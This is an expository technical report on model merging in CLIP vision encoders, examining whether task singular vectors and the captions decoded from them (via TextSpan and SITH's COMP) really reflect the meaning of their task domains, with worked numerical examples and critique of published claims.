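# Do task singular vectors in merged vision models carry the meaning of their domains?

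## Merged vision models, task singular vectors and three meanings of the claim

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The networks usually start as copies of a single pretrained model. Fine-tuning, a shorter extra round of training, then specializes each copy in one task, such as telling car models apart or reading handwritten digits. Merging adds the weight changes from all the fine-tuned copies to the original weights. The merged model can do all of the tasks, but usually somewhat less well than the specialized copies.

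Within one layer of the network, such a change is a matrix, which linear algebra can split into simple parts ordered by strength. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2024) applied this to image models, named the directions in those parts task singular vectors (TSVs), and described them as an "interpretable basis" for what each task contributes. *Model Merging*, Crisostomi's doctoral thesis (2026), translated some of the directions into short captions, found that those from a model trained on cars came out as "image of a car", and concluded that there is "a direct correspondence between TSVs and the semantic structure of the underlying data". That conclusion can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

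### CLIP's image encoder

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights set during training (a matrix), and passes the result on, often after a simple non-linear step. A vector of 768 numbers is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, and "direction" in this report means the direction of such an arrow.

Nearly all of this work uses CLIP, which consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, with outputs in the same vector space. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how it works. CLIP is trained on batches of images with their descriptions. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own description, and lowers it for all mismatched pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same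 way and 0 for two at right angles.) CLIP can then classify images with no further training. It encodes a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

The CLIP image encoders discussed here are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and ends up holding a summary of the image. The tokens then go through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the class token can pick up "red" from a patch showing an apple. The MLP block, a small neural network, then transforms each token separately.

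Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each computes something and adds it to what is already there. This running total is the residual stream, and because of it the class token's final vector is a plain sum: its starting value, plus what every attention block added, plus what every MLP added. A last matrix $P$ projects the total into the space that images share with texts. Leaving aside a normalisation step, and writing $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what the two blocks of layer $l$ add to the class token, the image's vector is

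$$P z^0 + \sum_l P a^l + \sum_l P m^l .$$

Every term in this sum lies in the shared space, so one can compare a single layer's contribution with texts, as one would an image embedding, and thus describe it in words. However, the sum covers only direct contributions. What an early layer adds also changes what later layers compute, and multiplying by $P$ does not capture that effect.

Three encoders appear repeatedly. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 each have 12 layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and about 86 million weights. They differ in patch size, which is 32 pixels on a side for ViT-B-32 and 16 for ViT-B-16. ViT-L-14 is larger, with 24 layers, a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide and about 307 million weights.

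### The task matrix and its singular vectors

Fine-tuning continues training the image encoder on labelled images from one dataset. Each task has its own classification head, a final linear layer that turns the encoder's output into scores for that task's classes. The heads stay separate when the encoders are merged, and the usual tests pair the merged encoder with the correct head for each dataset.

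Take one weight matrix in the encoder. Call it $W_0$ before fine-tuning and $W_i$ after fine-tuning on task $i$. The task matrix is the difference, $\Delta_i = W_i - W_0$. The simplest way to merge, task arithmetic, adds these up with a scaling factor $\alpha$:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \alpha \sum_i \Delta_i .$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a task matrix as a sum of parts, each built from just two vectors and a number:

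$$\Delta = U \Sigma V^\top = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and so do $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values. A two-by-two example shows all of it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 2\\ 5 & 11\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 6\\ 8 & 8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4 & -4\\ -3 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

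In the first part, every row is a multiple of (1, 1) and every column is a multiple of (3, 4), which makes it a rank-one matrix. Scaling these two vectors to length 1 gives the right singular vector $v_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and the left singular vector $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a singular value of about 14.1. The second part has $v_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$, $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and a singular value of about 7.1.

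Multiplying the matrix by the input (1, 1) gives (12, 16), all from the first part, because the second part turns (1, 1) into zero. The input (1, −1) gives (8, −6), all from the second part. For the input (1, 0), the first part contributes (6, 8) and the second contributes (4, −3). So a right singular vector is an input direction that determines which inputs a part responds to, and how strongly. The matching left singular vector is the direction of the output that the part adds in response. For a task matrix, the pair describes a response that fine-tuning added to what the pretrained layer already did.

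Two properties matter for any attempt to read meaning into these vectors. Flipping the signs of $u_j$ and $v_j$ together changes nothing in the matrix, so the SVD fixes a line and leaves open which end of it is the front. And the singular value measures only how far the weights moved. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, point out that what an output direction actually contributes also depends on how well incoming tokens line up with its input direction. A part with a huge singular value does nothing on images that never point its way. (Gentile and colleagues decompose the weights of CLIP's attention heads and multiply with the vector on the left, so in their paper the left singular vectors are the inputs and the right ones the outputs. Everything here follows the opposite convention, that of the TSV work.)

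The matrix a vector came from also matters. Each layer has query, key, value and output matrices in its attention block, and two more in its MLP. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix take their input from the residual stream, so their right singular vectors are residual-stream directions, up to the normalisation step. The output matrix and the second MLP matrix add their results to the residual stream, so their left singular vectors are residual-stream directions. The remaining vectors belong to spaces internal to a block, and $P$ has no direct meaning for them. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) notes that widely shared CLIP checkpoints stack the query, key and value weights into one tall matrix. In ViT-B-32, a left singular vector of that stack has 2,304 entries, three times the width of the residual stream, while a right singular vector still has 768.

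### How TSV-Merge combines the tasks

Gargiulo and colleagues built a merging method, TSV-Merge, on this decomposition. To merge $T$ tasks, it applies the following steps to each weight matrix in the encoder.

1. Compute the task matrix $\Delta_i$ for each task and take its SVD.
2. Keep only the top $k$ parts of each, the ones with the largest singular values, and throw away the rest. The method sets $k$ to $1/T$ of the total, so with a total of 768 parts each task keeps 96 if there are eight tasks and 38 if there are twenty.
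3. Put the surviving vectors of all tasks side by side: $U = [U_1 \,|\, \dots \,|\, U_T]$, likewise $V$, with all the singular values along the diagonal of one large $\Sigma$.
4. Replace $U$ and $V$ by the nearest matrices whose columns all stand at right angles. If $U = A D B^\top$ is the SVD of $U$ itself, the replacement is $U_\perp = A B^\top$, and the same recipe gives $V_\perp$.
5. Multiply back together and add the result to the pretrained weights: $W_0 + \alpha\, U_\perp \Sigma V_\perp^\top$. In their tests $\alpha = 1$ worked best, which removes the need to tune it.

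Layers whose weights do not form a matrix, such as the normalisation layers, fall back on plain task arithmetic.

The second step uses a theorem of Eckart and Young: of all matrices of rank $k$, the one formed by the top $k$ parts of the SVD is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the small example above, the first part alone accounts for 200 of the 250 units of squared weight. The theorem covers only the closeness of weights, not meaning or accuracy. Experiments showed that a few parts are also enough for accuracy. In ViT-B-32, keeping only 3% of them lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average.

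Step four orthogonalizes the vectors across tasks because the SVD makes them perpendicular only within each task. Crisostomi gives an example with two tasks that keep one part each. If their vectors are perpendicular, the tasks don't interfere. If the vectors lie on the same line, the two changes reinforce each other or cancel. In between, the interference grows with the cosine of the angle. Orthogonalizing removes the overlap, but it also turns each vector away from the direction given by its own task's SVD.

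The choice of $k$ gives each of the eight tasks 96 directions, for a total of 768, exactly the width of the residual stream. After step four, the tasks have divided that whole space among themselves, leaving no room for directions that belong to no task. *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026) instead lets the number of parts vary from task to task.

### The benchmarks

Most studies merge the same collections of image-classification tasks, in sets of 8, 14 and 20.

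| Set | Datasets |
|---|---|
| 8 tasks | Cars (car models), DTD (textures), EuroSAT (satellite photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs), MNIST (handwritten digits), RESISC45 (aerial photographs), SUN397 (scenes), SVHN (house numbers) |
| 14 tasks | the 8 above, plus CIFAR100 and STL10 (everyday objects and animals), Flowers102 (flowers), OxfordIIITPet (cats and dogs), PCAM (tissue under a microscope), FER2013 (facial expressions) |
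| 20 tasks | the 14 above, plus CIFAR10 (objects and animals), EMNIST (handwritten characters), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters), FashionMNIST (clothing), Food101 (dishes), RenderedSST2 (sentences from film reviews, rendered as pictures) |

A task's domain is the kind of images it involves. This is obvious for Cars or Flowers102, but less so for RenderedSST2, where every image shows a line of text and the task is to say whether the reviewer liked the film. "An image of text" would name the domain correctly but leave out the reviewer's opinion, which is what the model has to classify. The domains also overlap. MNIST, EMNIST and KMNIST all contain pale characters on black, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 share many of their objects, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 both contain overhead images of the ground. Dataset sizes range from 918 training images in Flowers102 to 257,144 in PCAM.

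The common setup makes results comparable, but it also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence than it seems. Gargiulo and colleagues reused existing fine-tuned checkpoints, and *No Task Left Behind* (2025) took its checkpoints from the same earlier work. If one model fine-tuned on cars has an unusually readable direction, several papers may find it. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) is an exception because it fine-tuned its own 20 CLIP models on the same tasks.

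### Description, discrimination and function

"Task singular vectors reflect the semantics of their domain" could be a claim about description, namely that the text nearest to a vector names its domain. One can check this by projecting the vector into the shared space, computing its cosine similarity with a list of candidate texts, and seeing whether the closest text is about cars when the task is Cars. This check uses no images and does not measure the merged model's behavior.

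It could instead be a claim about discrimination, that a task's leading directions together fit images of its own domain better than the directions of other tasks do. Crisostomi, Zirilli and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, use this to guess which task an unlabelled image belongs to. They run the image through a merged model, take its vector $z$ at a chosen layer, and measure how much of $z$ is left over after projecting it onto the space spanned by each task's right singular vectors $V_i$:

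$$r_i = \lVert z - V_i V_i^\top z \rVert .$$

The task with the smallest remainder fits best. Suppose $z$ is (3, 4), task A has the single direction (0, 1) and task B has (1, 0). Task A leaves a remainder of 3 and task B a remainder of 4, so A fits better. The calculation uses no texts. It also uses no singular values or output directions, so $r_i$ measures whether an image lies within a task's input directions and does not measure what the layer does with them.

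In the most demanding sense, the claim means that the model's ability to recognise the domain's content depends on the direction. Only an intervention can show this, by removing or rescaling the direction and checking whether accuracy on that domain falls more than it would if another direction of the same strength were removed. Gandelsman and colleagues ran a test of this type on whole blocks of CLIP. They replaced everything the MLPs add directly to the output with its average over many images, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L-14. Classification therefore hardly depends on how those direct contributions vary from image to image.

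Suppose the caption nearest to the strongest direction of the MNIST model is "a handwritten digit", which describes the domain correctly. The 20-task set also includes EMNIST, whose images look almost the same. Crisostomi notes that the two tasks share a large portion of their right singular directions, so an MNIST image may fit the EMNIST directions just as well as its own. Discrimination would then fail, even though the caption is still correct.

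In the 8-task set, which has neither EMNIST nor KMNIST, MNIST's directions may well fit MNIST images best by a wide margin. But one of them could represent only a black background with something white in the middle, a feature that Crisostomi suggests all three character datasets share. Nearly every MNIST image has a large component along such a direction and hardly any satellite photograph does, so it separates the domains well. But the feature is the same for a 3 and an 8, so the model might read digits just as well with the direction removed. The direction would then discriminate between domains without having a function in reading digits.

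A vector can also be important to a task even if its caption is absurd. A direction that separates closed loops from open strokes would help a great deal in telling an 8 from a 3, but a list of captions about objects and places may contain nothing close to it.

Crisostomi conflates two of these readings by writing that mid-layer TSVs "capture precisely the semantic differences the router exploits" (the router is the part of MASS that compares the remainders). The captions are evidence about description, while the router's success is evidence about discrimination. Both use the same set of vectors, but the remainder $r_i$ weights all $k$ directions equally, regardless of strength, while a caption may reflect only a few of them. The directions that produce "image of a car" may therefore not be the ones that let the router match a photograph of a car to the right task.

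## Captions decoded from task singular vectors

To judge the caption "image of a car", we need to know how a vector is turned into a caption. The basic method comes from work on language models. Researchers take a direction inside the network, multiply it by the network's output matrix, and see which words score highest.

In 2022 interpretability researchers did this with the singular vectors of GPT-2, a language model. Its last matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. A singular vector of the same length as the residual stream can be multiplied by this matrix to find its top-scoring tokens. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the resulting lists often made sense. One attention head near the output had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings and newspapers. The researchers judged roughly 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors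 in the later layers to be readable, while random matrices gave lists without any theme.

Two of their findings are reasons for caution with image models too. The direction with the largest singular value was usually uninformative, because it tended to decode to the most common words in the language. The two ends of a direction could also differ in meaning. In one head, one end gave words about fire and the other gave words about ice, so a decoder that reads only one end can miss half the content.

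CLIP's image encoder has no vocabulary, and any sentence has a vector in the space that $P$ maps into. So someone first has to write a list of candidate texts, called the caption pool, and the decoder can only return a text from that list.

### TextSpan

The decoder used in the merging work is TextSpan, which Gandelsman and colleagues built to label CLIP's attention heads. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own contribution to the residual stream. To label one head, they ran $K$ images through the model, recorded what the head added to the class token for each image, and projected it with $P$. This gives vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ in the shared space. TextSpan looks for a small set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among them:

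$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the average output, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the chosen texts. There is no formula for the best set, so TextSpan builds one greedily from a pool of general image descriptions written by ChatGPT-3.5:

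1. Encode every text in the pool, and keep the part of its vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
2. Take the dot product of each text with each of the $K$ outputs. The variance of these $K$ numbers is the text's score.
3. Put the text with the highest score on the list.
4. Subtract the component along the chosen text from every output and from every text.
5. Go back to step 2, until the list has the desired length.

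Suppose four images give the outputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "a red thing" at (1, 0), "a round thing" at (0, 1) and "a red ball" at (0.8, 0.6). The dot products with "a red thing" are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so its score, which is their variance, is 9. "A red ball" scores 6.12 and "a round thing" scores 1. TextSpan picks "a red thing" and sets the first coordinate of every output and caption to zero. The outputs become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "a red ball" becomes (0, 0.6). In the second round "a round thing" scores 1 and "a red ball" scores 0.36, so TextSpan picks "a round thing". Later entries on a list therefore describe what the earlier ones left over, and may look odd when read alone.

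Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 in this way. Many lists had an obvious theme. One head's list included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another's included "Picture taken in Cyprus" and "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". Two further checks supported the labels. The image regions that contributed most to the "isosceles triangle" direction contained triangles. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the group of images where it had been lowest from 48% to 73%.

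Others have since applied the same kind of text decomposition to spectral directions in CLIP. These are the principal components of a head's output, the directions along which it varies most from image to image, so finding them still requires running images through the model.

### Weight directions in place of images

Task singular vectors come from weight changes, not images. Crisostomi acknowledges in the thesis that TextSpan was designed for image embeddings, but applies it to these vectors anyway. Mechanically, this only requires replacing the decoder's $K$ image outputs with $k$ singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each multiplied by $P$. However, the replacement changes what the score in step 2 measures.

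For a text $t$, the dot product with the $i$-th projected vector is $t \cdot P v_i$, which equals $(P^\top t) \cdot v_i$. The variance over the $k$ vectors is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((P^\top t)\cdot v_i\big)^2 \;-\; \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (P^\top t)\cdot v_i\Big)^2 .$$

The decoder uses $P^\top$ to map the text $t$ back into the residual stream. Because the $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the first sum is the squared length of the part of $P^\top t$ that lies in the task subspace. The MASS router does something similar with an image. If the $v_i$ are the same right singular vectors that the router uses, the first caption is roughly the text that the router would match most closely to that task.

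The formula does not include the singular values, so the strongest direction counts as much as the ninety-sixth unless each vector is first multiplied by its singular value. Image activations already reflect this kind of weighting, because a direction that few images activate produces little variance. With weight directions, the decoder could choose a text because it fits a direction along which fine-tuning barely changed the weights, or one that no image activates.

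The second term causes a smaller problem. If a text has a dot product of 0.5 with each of two directions, the variance is zero and the text ranks last. Flipping the sign of the second direction leaves the task matrix unchanged, but the dot products become 0.5 and −0.5 and the variance rises to 0.25. The ranking therefore depends partly on signs that the SVD routine picks arbitrarily. If the signs are random, the term removes on average $1/k$ of the score for $k$ vectors, which is about 1% for 96 vectors and half for two. For a single vector, the variance is always zero, so TextSpan in its original form cannot choose a text. One would have to use the largest dot product or cosine instead, and decide which sign of the vector to interpret.

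The method could still produce a meaningful descriptive finding, such as a text that lies largely inside the Cars subspace and hardly inside the others. However, Gandelsman and colleagues supported their labels with evidence from image regions and from removing heads, and that evidence does not support labels derived from weights alone.

### The MASS captions

Crisostomi and colleagues decoded layers 3 and 10 of ViT-B-32 for four tasks. They number layers from zero, so these are the fourth and eleventh of the model's twelve layers.

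| Task | Caption at layer 10 | Caption at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (car models) | Image of a car | Aerial view of a hamlet |
| DTD (textures) | Close-up of a textured mesh | Image with a penguin |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | An image of the number 8 | Photo taken in Santorini, Greece |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | Aerial view of a farmland | Rural windmill silhouette |

The appendix extends this to the other four of the eight tasks: SVHN, GTSRB, SUN397 and RESISC45. Its quoted captions include "An image of the number 4", which suits SVHN, and "Aerial view of an industrial area", which suits RESISC45.

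At layer 10, all four captions in the table fit their tasks. They name four different subjects, so a single caption that lies near every vector can't explain the result. The contrast with layer 3 is also some evidence that the decoder doesn't produce a fitting caption for just any vector, since it should then have done so at layer 3 too. Measuring how often a meaningless vector gets a fitting caption requires control runs.

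The captions identify broad families of images, but these results don't show that they can distinguish similar datasets. "Image of a car" names the whole domain, but "An image of the number 8" names one class out of ten, and meshes and farmland are only part of what DTD and EuroSAT contain. The captions for MNIST and SVHN would be just as convincing if swapped, although MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains house numbers. The same is true of EuroSAT and RESISC45, since both include farmland and industrial areas. "Aerial view of a hamlet", the nonsense caption for Cars, would have seemed correct for EuroSAT.

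Captions this general can leave out differences that affect accuracy, as Crisostomi and colleagues' problem with EMNIST shows. A common software library supplies the EMNIST images rotated and flipped. A model fine-tuned on them was extremely similar to the MNIST model, yet each did very poorly on the other's images. Crisostomi and colleagues fixed this by correcting the images' orientation and fine-tuning again. The caption "An image of the number 8" would fit both original models equally well and would not reveal the difference in orientation that caused the poor accuracy.

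They also compared architectures and found that the vectors from layer 21 of ViT-L-14 and layer 10 of ViT-B-32 gave "almost equal phrases" for the same tasks. They take this as a hint that text could one day help to transfer information between models of different sizes. This agreement is better evidence than another caption from the same model would be, because the two encoders have different weights and widths. Captions drawn at random from a large pool would almost never agree. But the table's captions all come from ViT-B-32, and the comparison is reported without the number of tasks or a measure of similarity. Agreement between the models also doesn't show that a caption is right. If the shared pool has only a few texts about cars, both models are likely to give similar captions for any vector that is even loosely related to cars.

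### From "suggest" to "confirms"

The captions are a side result in MASS. Crisostomi and colleagues used the same abstract in the preprint and at ICLR in 2026. It covers the router, its storage requirements and its accuracy, but doesn't mention meaning or captions. The stronger statements appear in the body of the preprint and, a year later, in the thesis.

In the preprint, Crisostomi and colleagues say they "attempt to interpret" the vectors and that the results "confirm" that the vectors capture meaningful associations between images and language. They are more careful about depth, writing that the odd captions at layer 3 "suggest" that early layers encode generic or low-level features. In the thesis, Crisostomi drops the word "attempt", changes "suggest" to "confirms", and adds the sentence about "a direct correspondence" between singular vectors and the structure of the data. The thesis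 section describes the same captions from the same layers and gives no new experiment to support the stronger wording.

The captions suggest that, for several tasks, a text about the right sort of image lies near the late-layer directions. This is a weaker claim than "direct correspondence", which on an ordinary reading means that one could go from a particular singular vector to a particular part of the data, and perhaps back. The table gives one caption for a whole group of vectors at one layer. It does not show whether the first vector of the Cars matrix is about cars, whether forty vectors each contribute a little, or whether some are about wheels and others about showrooms.

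### Details missing from the published method

Anyone repeating the decoding has to guess at much of it. Crisostomi and colleagues do not report which weight matrix they decoded within a layer, whether they used left or right singular vectors, how many they used, what was in the caption pool, or how they chose the one caption to show. The thesis section on the captions is no more specific. The README of the public code lists a script called interpret.py with the description "Interpretability analysis of task vectors", but gives no settings for it. The script itself may settle several of these points, some of which would change what the captions mean.

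The preprint is inconsistent about whether its captions describe left or right singular vectors. Its stated aim is to interpret the vectors "used for routing", and the router uses right singular vectors, which are input directions. But the same passage describes TextSpan as revealing how the weight changes affect the model's representation, which concerns output directions, the left singular vectors. If the caption belongs to an input direction, fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to tokens that already contain something car-like. The pretrained CLIP could have put it there, since it already represented cars before fine-tuning. Only a caption that belongs to an output direction describes what the fine-tuned layer produces, in this case something car-like that it has learned to add to the token.

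The choice of matrix also matters because, when the matrix is square, a decoder can caption the wrong singular vectors without raising an error. The attention output matrix of ViT-B-32 is square, so its right singular vectors have 768 entries, just like its left ones. But the right singular vectors describe the combined outputs of the twelve heads before these re-enter the residual stream, so their captions are meaningless.

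TextSpan returns a ranked list of texts, and the table shows one entry per task and layer. The results are fairly impressive if that entry is always the first, but much less so if the authors picked the entry that best illustrated the task. If one text in twenty suits a task by chance, a list of twenty would contain a suitable one almost two times in three. Gandelsman and colleagues printed the top five texts for each head, so that readers could see whether the list was coherent.

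The preprint does not explain its choice of layer for the captions. The router identified tasks best at layer 9 in ViT-B-32 and layer 20 in ViT-L-14, but the captions come from the next layer in each model. This may mean little, since the neighboring layers are also good for routing.

MASS quite likely reused the ChatGPT pool of captions or something close to it. Its captions "Photo taken in Santorini, Greece" and "An image of the number 8" follow the same patterns as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and "An image of the number 3" in the CLIP head labels. Such reuse would count slightly in favor of the results, because nobody would have written the texts with these eight datasets in mind. It would also explain why the digits did so well, as the pool contains sentences about numbers.

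The captions also may not describe a merged model. The preprint describes the singular vectors as "associated with the Cars dataset", which probably means they come from the separate Cars task matrix. If so, the captions describe what one fine-tuned model learned. The merged weights contain these vectors only after TSV-Merge's orthogonalizing step has rotated them. Decoding the Cars vectors before and after that step would show whether "Image of a car" survives, but Crisostomi and colleagues report no such comparison. The rotation may be too small to matter for most tasks, but it can hardly be small for both MNIST and EMNIST, which share many of their directions.

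The fine-tuned models changed between the preprint and the published code. For the preprint, Crisostomi and colleagues took nearly all checkpoints from earlier work. They later retrained all of them because, they write in the README, the old DTD model had probably learned from an unknown split of the images. With the new models, the average accuracy of TSV-Merge on eight tasks with ViT-B-32 fell from 85.8% in the preprint to 83.2% in the thesis, but the captions in the thesis are the same. If Crisostomi and colleagues decoded the new models and got the same captions, this is a successful replication on independently trained weights and deserved a mention. If they reused the old captions, "Close-up of a textured mesh" comes from the DTD checkpoint they no longer trusted. Crisostomi does not say which they did in the section on the captions.

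### Why layer 3 may only look meaningless

The claim that early layers are generic rests on captions such as "Image with a penguin" for a texture model. These captions would be good evidence if the decoder worked equally well at every depth, but there are reasons to doubt that it does.

CLIP trains $P$ only on the class token at the end of the encoder. Applying $P$ to a direction from layer 3 assumes that a feature has the same direction there as it does eight layers later. Nothing in CLIP's training enforces this. The model could represent wheels along one direction in layer 3, and a later layer could detect that direction and write "car" along an unrelated one.

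A rough calculation shows how much the decoder leaves out. Suppose a direction $v$ gets a little stronger in the class token after layer 3. If one treats each later layer as approximately linear, with $A_l$ for what layer $l$ adds in response, and ignores the normalisation and the other tokens, the image's final vector changes by

$$P\,(I + A_{11})(I + A_{10})\cdots(I + A_4)\,v .$$

The decoder uses $P v$, which treats every $A_l$ as zero. For a direction written at the end of layer 3, multiplying out the eight brackets gives 256 terms, and the decoder keeps only $P v$. For a direction written at the end of layer 10, only $(I + A_{11})$ remains, so $P v$ is one of two terms. The number of dropped terms does not measure the error, because the terms differ in size, but the approximation is clearly riskier at layer 3.

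Suppose, in two dimensions, that $P$ leaves vectors unchanged and $v$ is (1, 0). If the later layers respond to $v$ by adding (0, 3), the final change in the output is (1, 3). With "Aerial view of a hamlet" at (1, 0) and "Image of a car" at (0.32, 0.95), the decoder picks the hamlet caption with a cosine of 1, even though the final change points almost exactly toward the car caption.

An experiment on CLIP suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Gandelsman and colleagues also ran their averaging test on the attention blocks, starting from the first layer, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers. The early layers therefore contribute little directly to classification, so they labelled only heads in the last four. Layer 10 of ViT-B-32 is among that model's last four layers, while layer 3 is well before them.

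The content of the layer 3 captions also counts against reading them as a sign of generic features. Gandelsman and colleagues' label pool includes "Sepia-toned photograph", "High-contrast black and white" and "Minimalist white backdrop". If layer 3 encoded simple visual properties in a form that $P$ could decode, we would expect captions like these. "High-contrast black and white" would have fit MNIST very well, but the decoder returned a caption about a Greek island. If MASS used a similar pool, the captions seem more likely to come from a decoder that fails at this layer than from a faithful reading of low-level features.

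GPT-2's singular vectors also became harder to interpret closer to the input, and from about layer 5 down, most had no clear theme. A few directions in these early layers still had one, and others seemed to handle punctuation or word fragments. The early layers therefore did have content, but a list of top tokens shows some kinds of content poorly.

The early layers may still be generic. Vision networks commonly detect edges and colors before objects, and fine-tuning on cars may change layer 3 in ways that have little to do with cars. But we would expect unreadable captions whether or not the early layers are generic, so we can't use them to tell which is true. One test would be to fit a linear map from the tokens at layer 3 to the tokens at the end, using ordinary images, and decode the vectors through that map. Another test, which needs no texts, would be to collect the images with the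 largest component along a layer 3 direction and see what they have in common. Crisostomi and colleagues report neither test.

Their routing results give a reason to try TextSpan at layer 3 on STL10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. The router identified STL10 more easily from layers 3 to 5, so the directions there evidently carry some information about the domain. If TextSpan still produced nonsense at layer 3, a nonsense caption would no longer be evidence that a layer lacks information about its task.

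## Concept lists for each vector, counted by an automated judge

Each MASS caption covers a whole group of vectors. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), the method of Gentile and colleagues, gives every singular vector its own short list of concepts, such as "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island", so one can count how many of a fine-tuned model's vectors relate to its task. SITH is also much better documented than the MASS captions, and its documentation includes the exact prompts.

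### From an attention head to the shared space

An attention head determines which tokens to take information from, and also what to copy from them. SITH ignores the first part and analyzes the second, which depends only on fixed weights. In ViT-L-14, the head multiplies a token's vector by its value matrix $W_V$, which turns 1,024 numbers into 64. It then multiplies the result by its share of the output matrix, $W_O$, which turns the 64 numbers back into 1,024. The product

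$$M = W_O W_V$$

is the head's value-output matrix.

$M$ has 1,024 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. It therefore has 64 pairs of singular vectors, and the last four layers, with 16 heads each, have 4,096 pairs. The input and output directions are both in the residual stream, so SITH doesn't risk captioning a vector from a space internal to the block. Gentile and colleagues mostly decode the output directions, because these directly affect the image's final vector.

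To decode an output direction $u$, they apply CLIP's final normalisation step and $P$, and scale the result to length 1. They then correct for what researchers call the modality gap. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate narrow cones, so an image and its own description still point in noticeably different directions. The correction comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, who wrote CLIP embeddings as sums of a few concepts. It subtracts the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from the projected vector and the average text embedding $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ from each concept $t$:

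$$\hat u = \mathrm{norm}\big(\mathrm{norm}(P\,\mathrm{LN}(u)) - \mu_{\text{img}}\big), \qquad \hat t = \mathrm{norm}\big(\mathrm{norm}(t) - \mu_{\text{txt}}\big).$$

Here LN is the normalisation step and norm scales a vector to length 1. Gentile and colleagues compute the average image from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. This average is a small exception to their description of SITH as "data-free".

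I worry more about subtracting $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from a vector that isn't an image embedding. A singular vector is only one part of such an embedding, and its projection may lie well outside the image cone. If so, the subtraction adds the same component to every vector, pointing away from the average image, which could pull many lists toward the same concepts.

### How COMP chooses the concepts

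The candidates come from ConceptNet 5.5, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases, compared with 3,498 entries in TextSpan's pool. The simplest decoder, which Gentile and colleagues call top-k, would list the $k$ concepts with the highest cosine similarity to $\hat u$. They point out that it handles combinations of concepts badly. If a vector represents a red apple and the pool has only "red" and "apple", the nearest concept gives half the meaning.

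They therefore write $\hat u$ as a sum of a few concepts with coefficients that cannot be negative. Their algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), builds the sum one concept at a time. It keeps track of the residual $r$, the part of $\hat u$ that the sum does not yet explain, and in each round it adds the concept with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = r\cdot \hat t \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \hat t\cdot \hat s .$$

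$S$ is the set of concepts already on the list. The first term rewards a concept for explaining the residual, which is what is left of the vector. The second, the coherence term, rewards a concept for resembling those already chosen. In the first round $S$ is empty, so only the first term applies. After each choice, COMP refits all the coefficients by least squares and recalculates the residual. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP becomes ordinary non-negative matching pursuit. For the lists discussed here, Gentile and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and stopped after five concepts.

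In an invented example, the vector is $\hat u = (0.92, 0.31, 0.23)$ and the pool has three concepts: "beach" at (1, 0, 0), "invoice" at (0, 1, 0) and "surfing" at (0.6, 0, 0.8). In the first round, "beach" scores 0.92, "surfing" 0.74 and "invoice" 0.31. COMP picks "beach" with a coefficient of 0.92, which leaves the residual (0, 0.31, 0.23).

In the second round, "invoice" has a dot product of 0.31 with the residual and no similarity to "beach", so its score is 0.31. "Surfing" has a dot product of 0.18, but its similarity of 0.6 to "beach" adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a total of 0.36. COMP picks "surfing", and the refitted sum is 0.75 "beach" plus 0.29 "surfing". The residual is now (0, 0.31, 0), so the entire "invoice" component remains unexplained.

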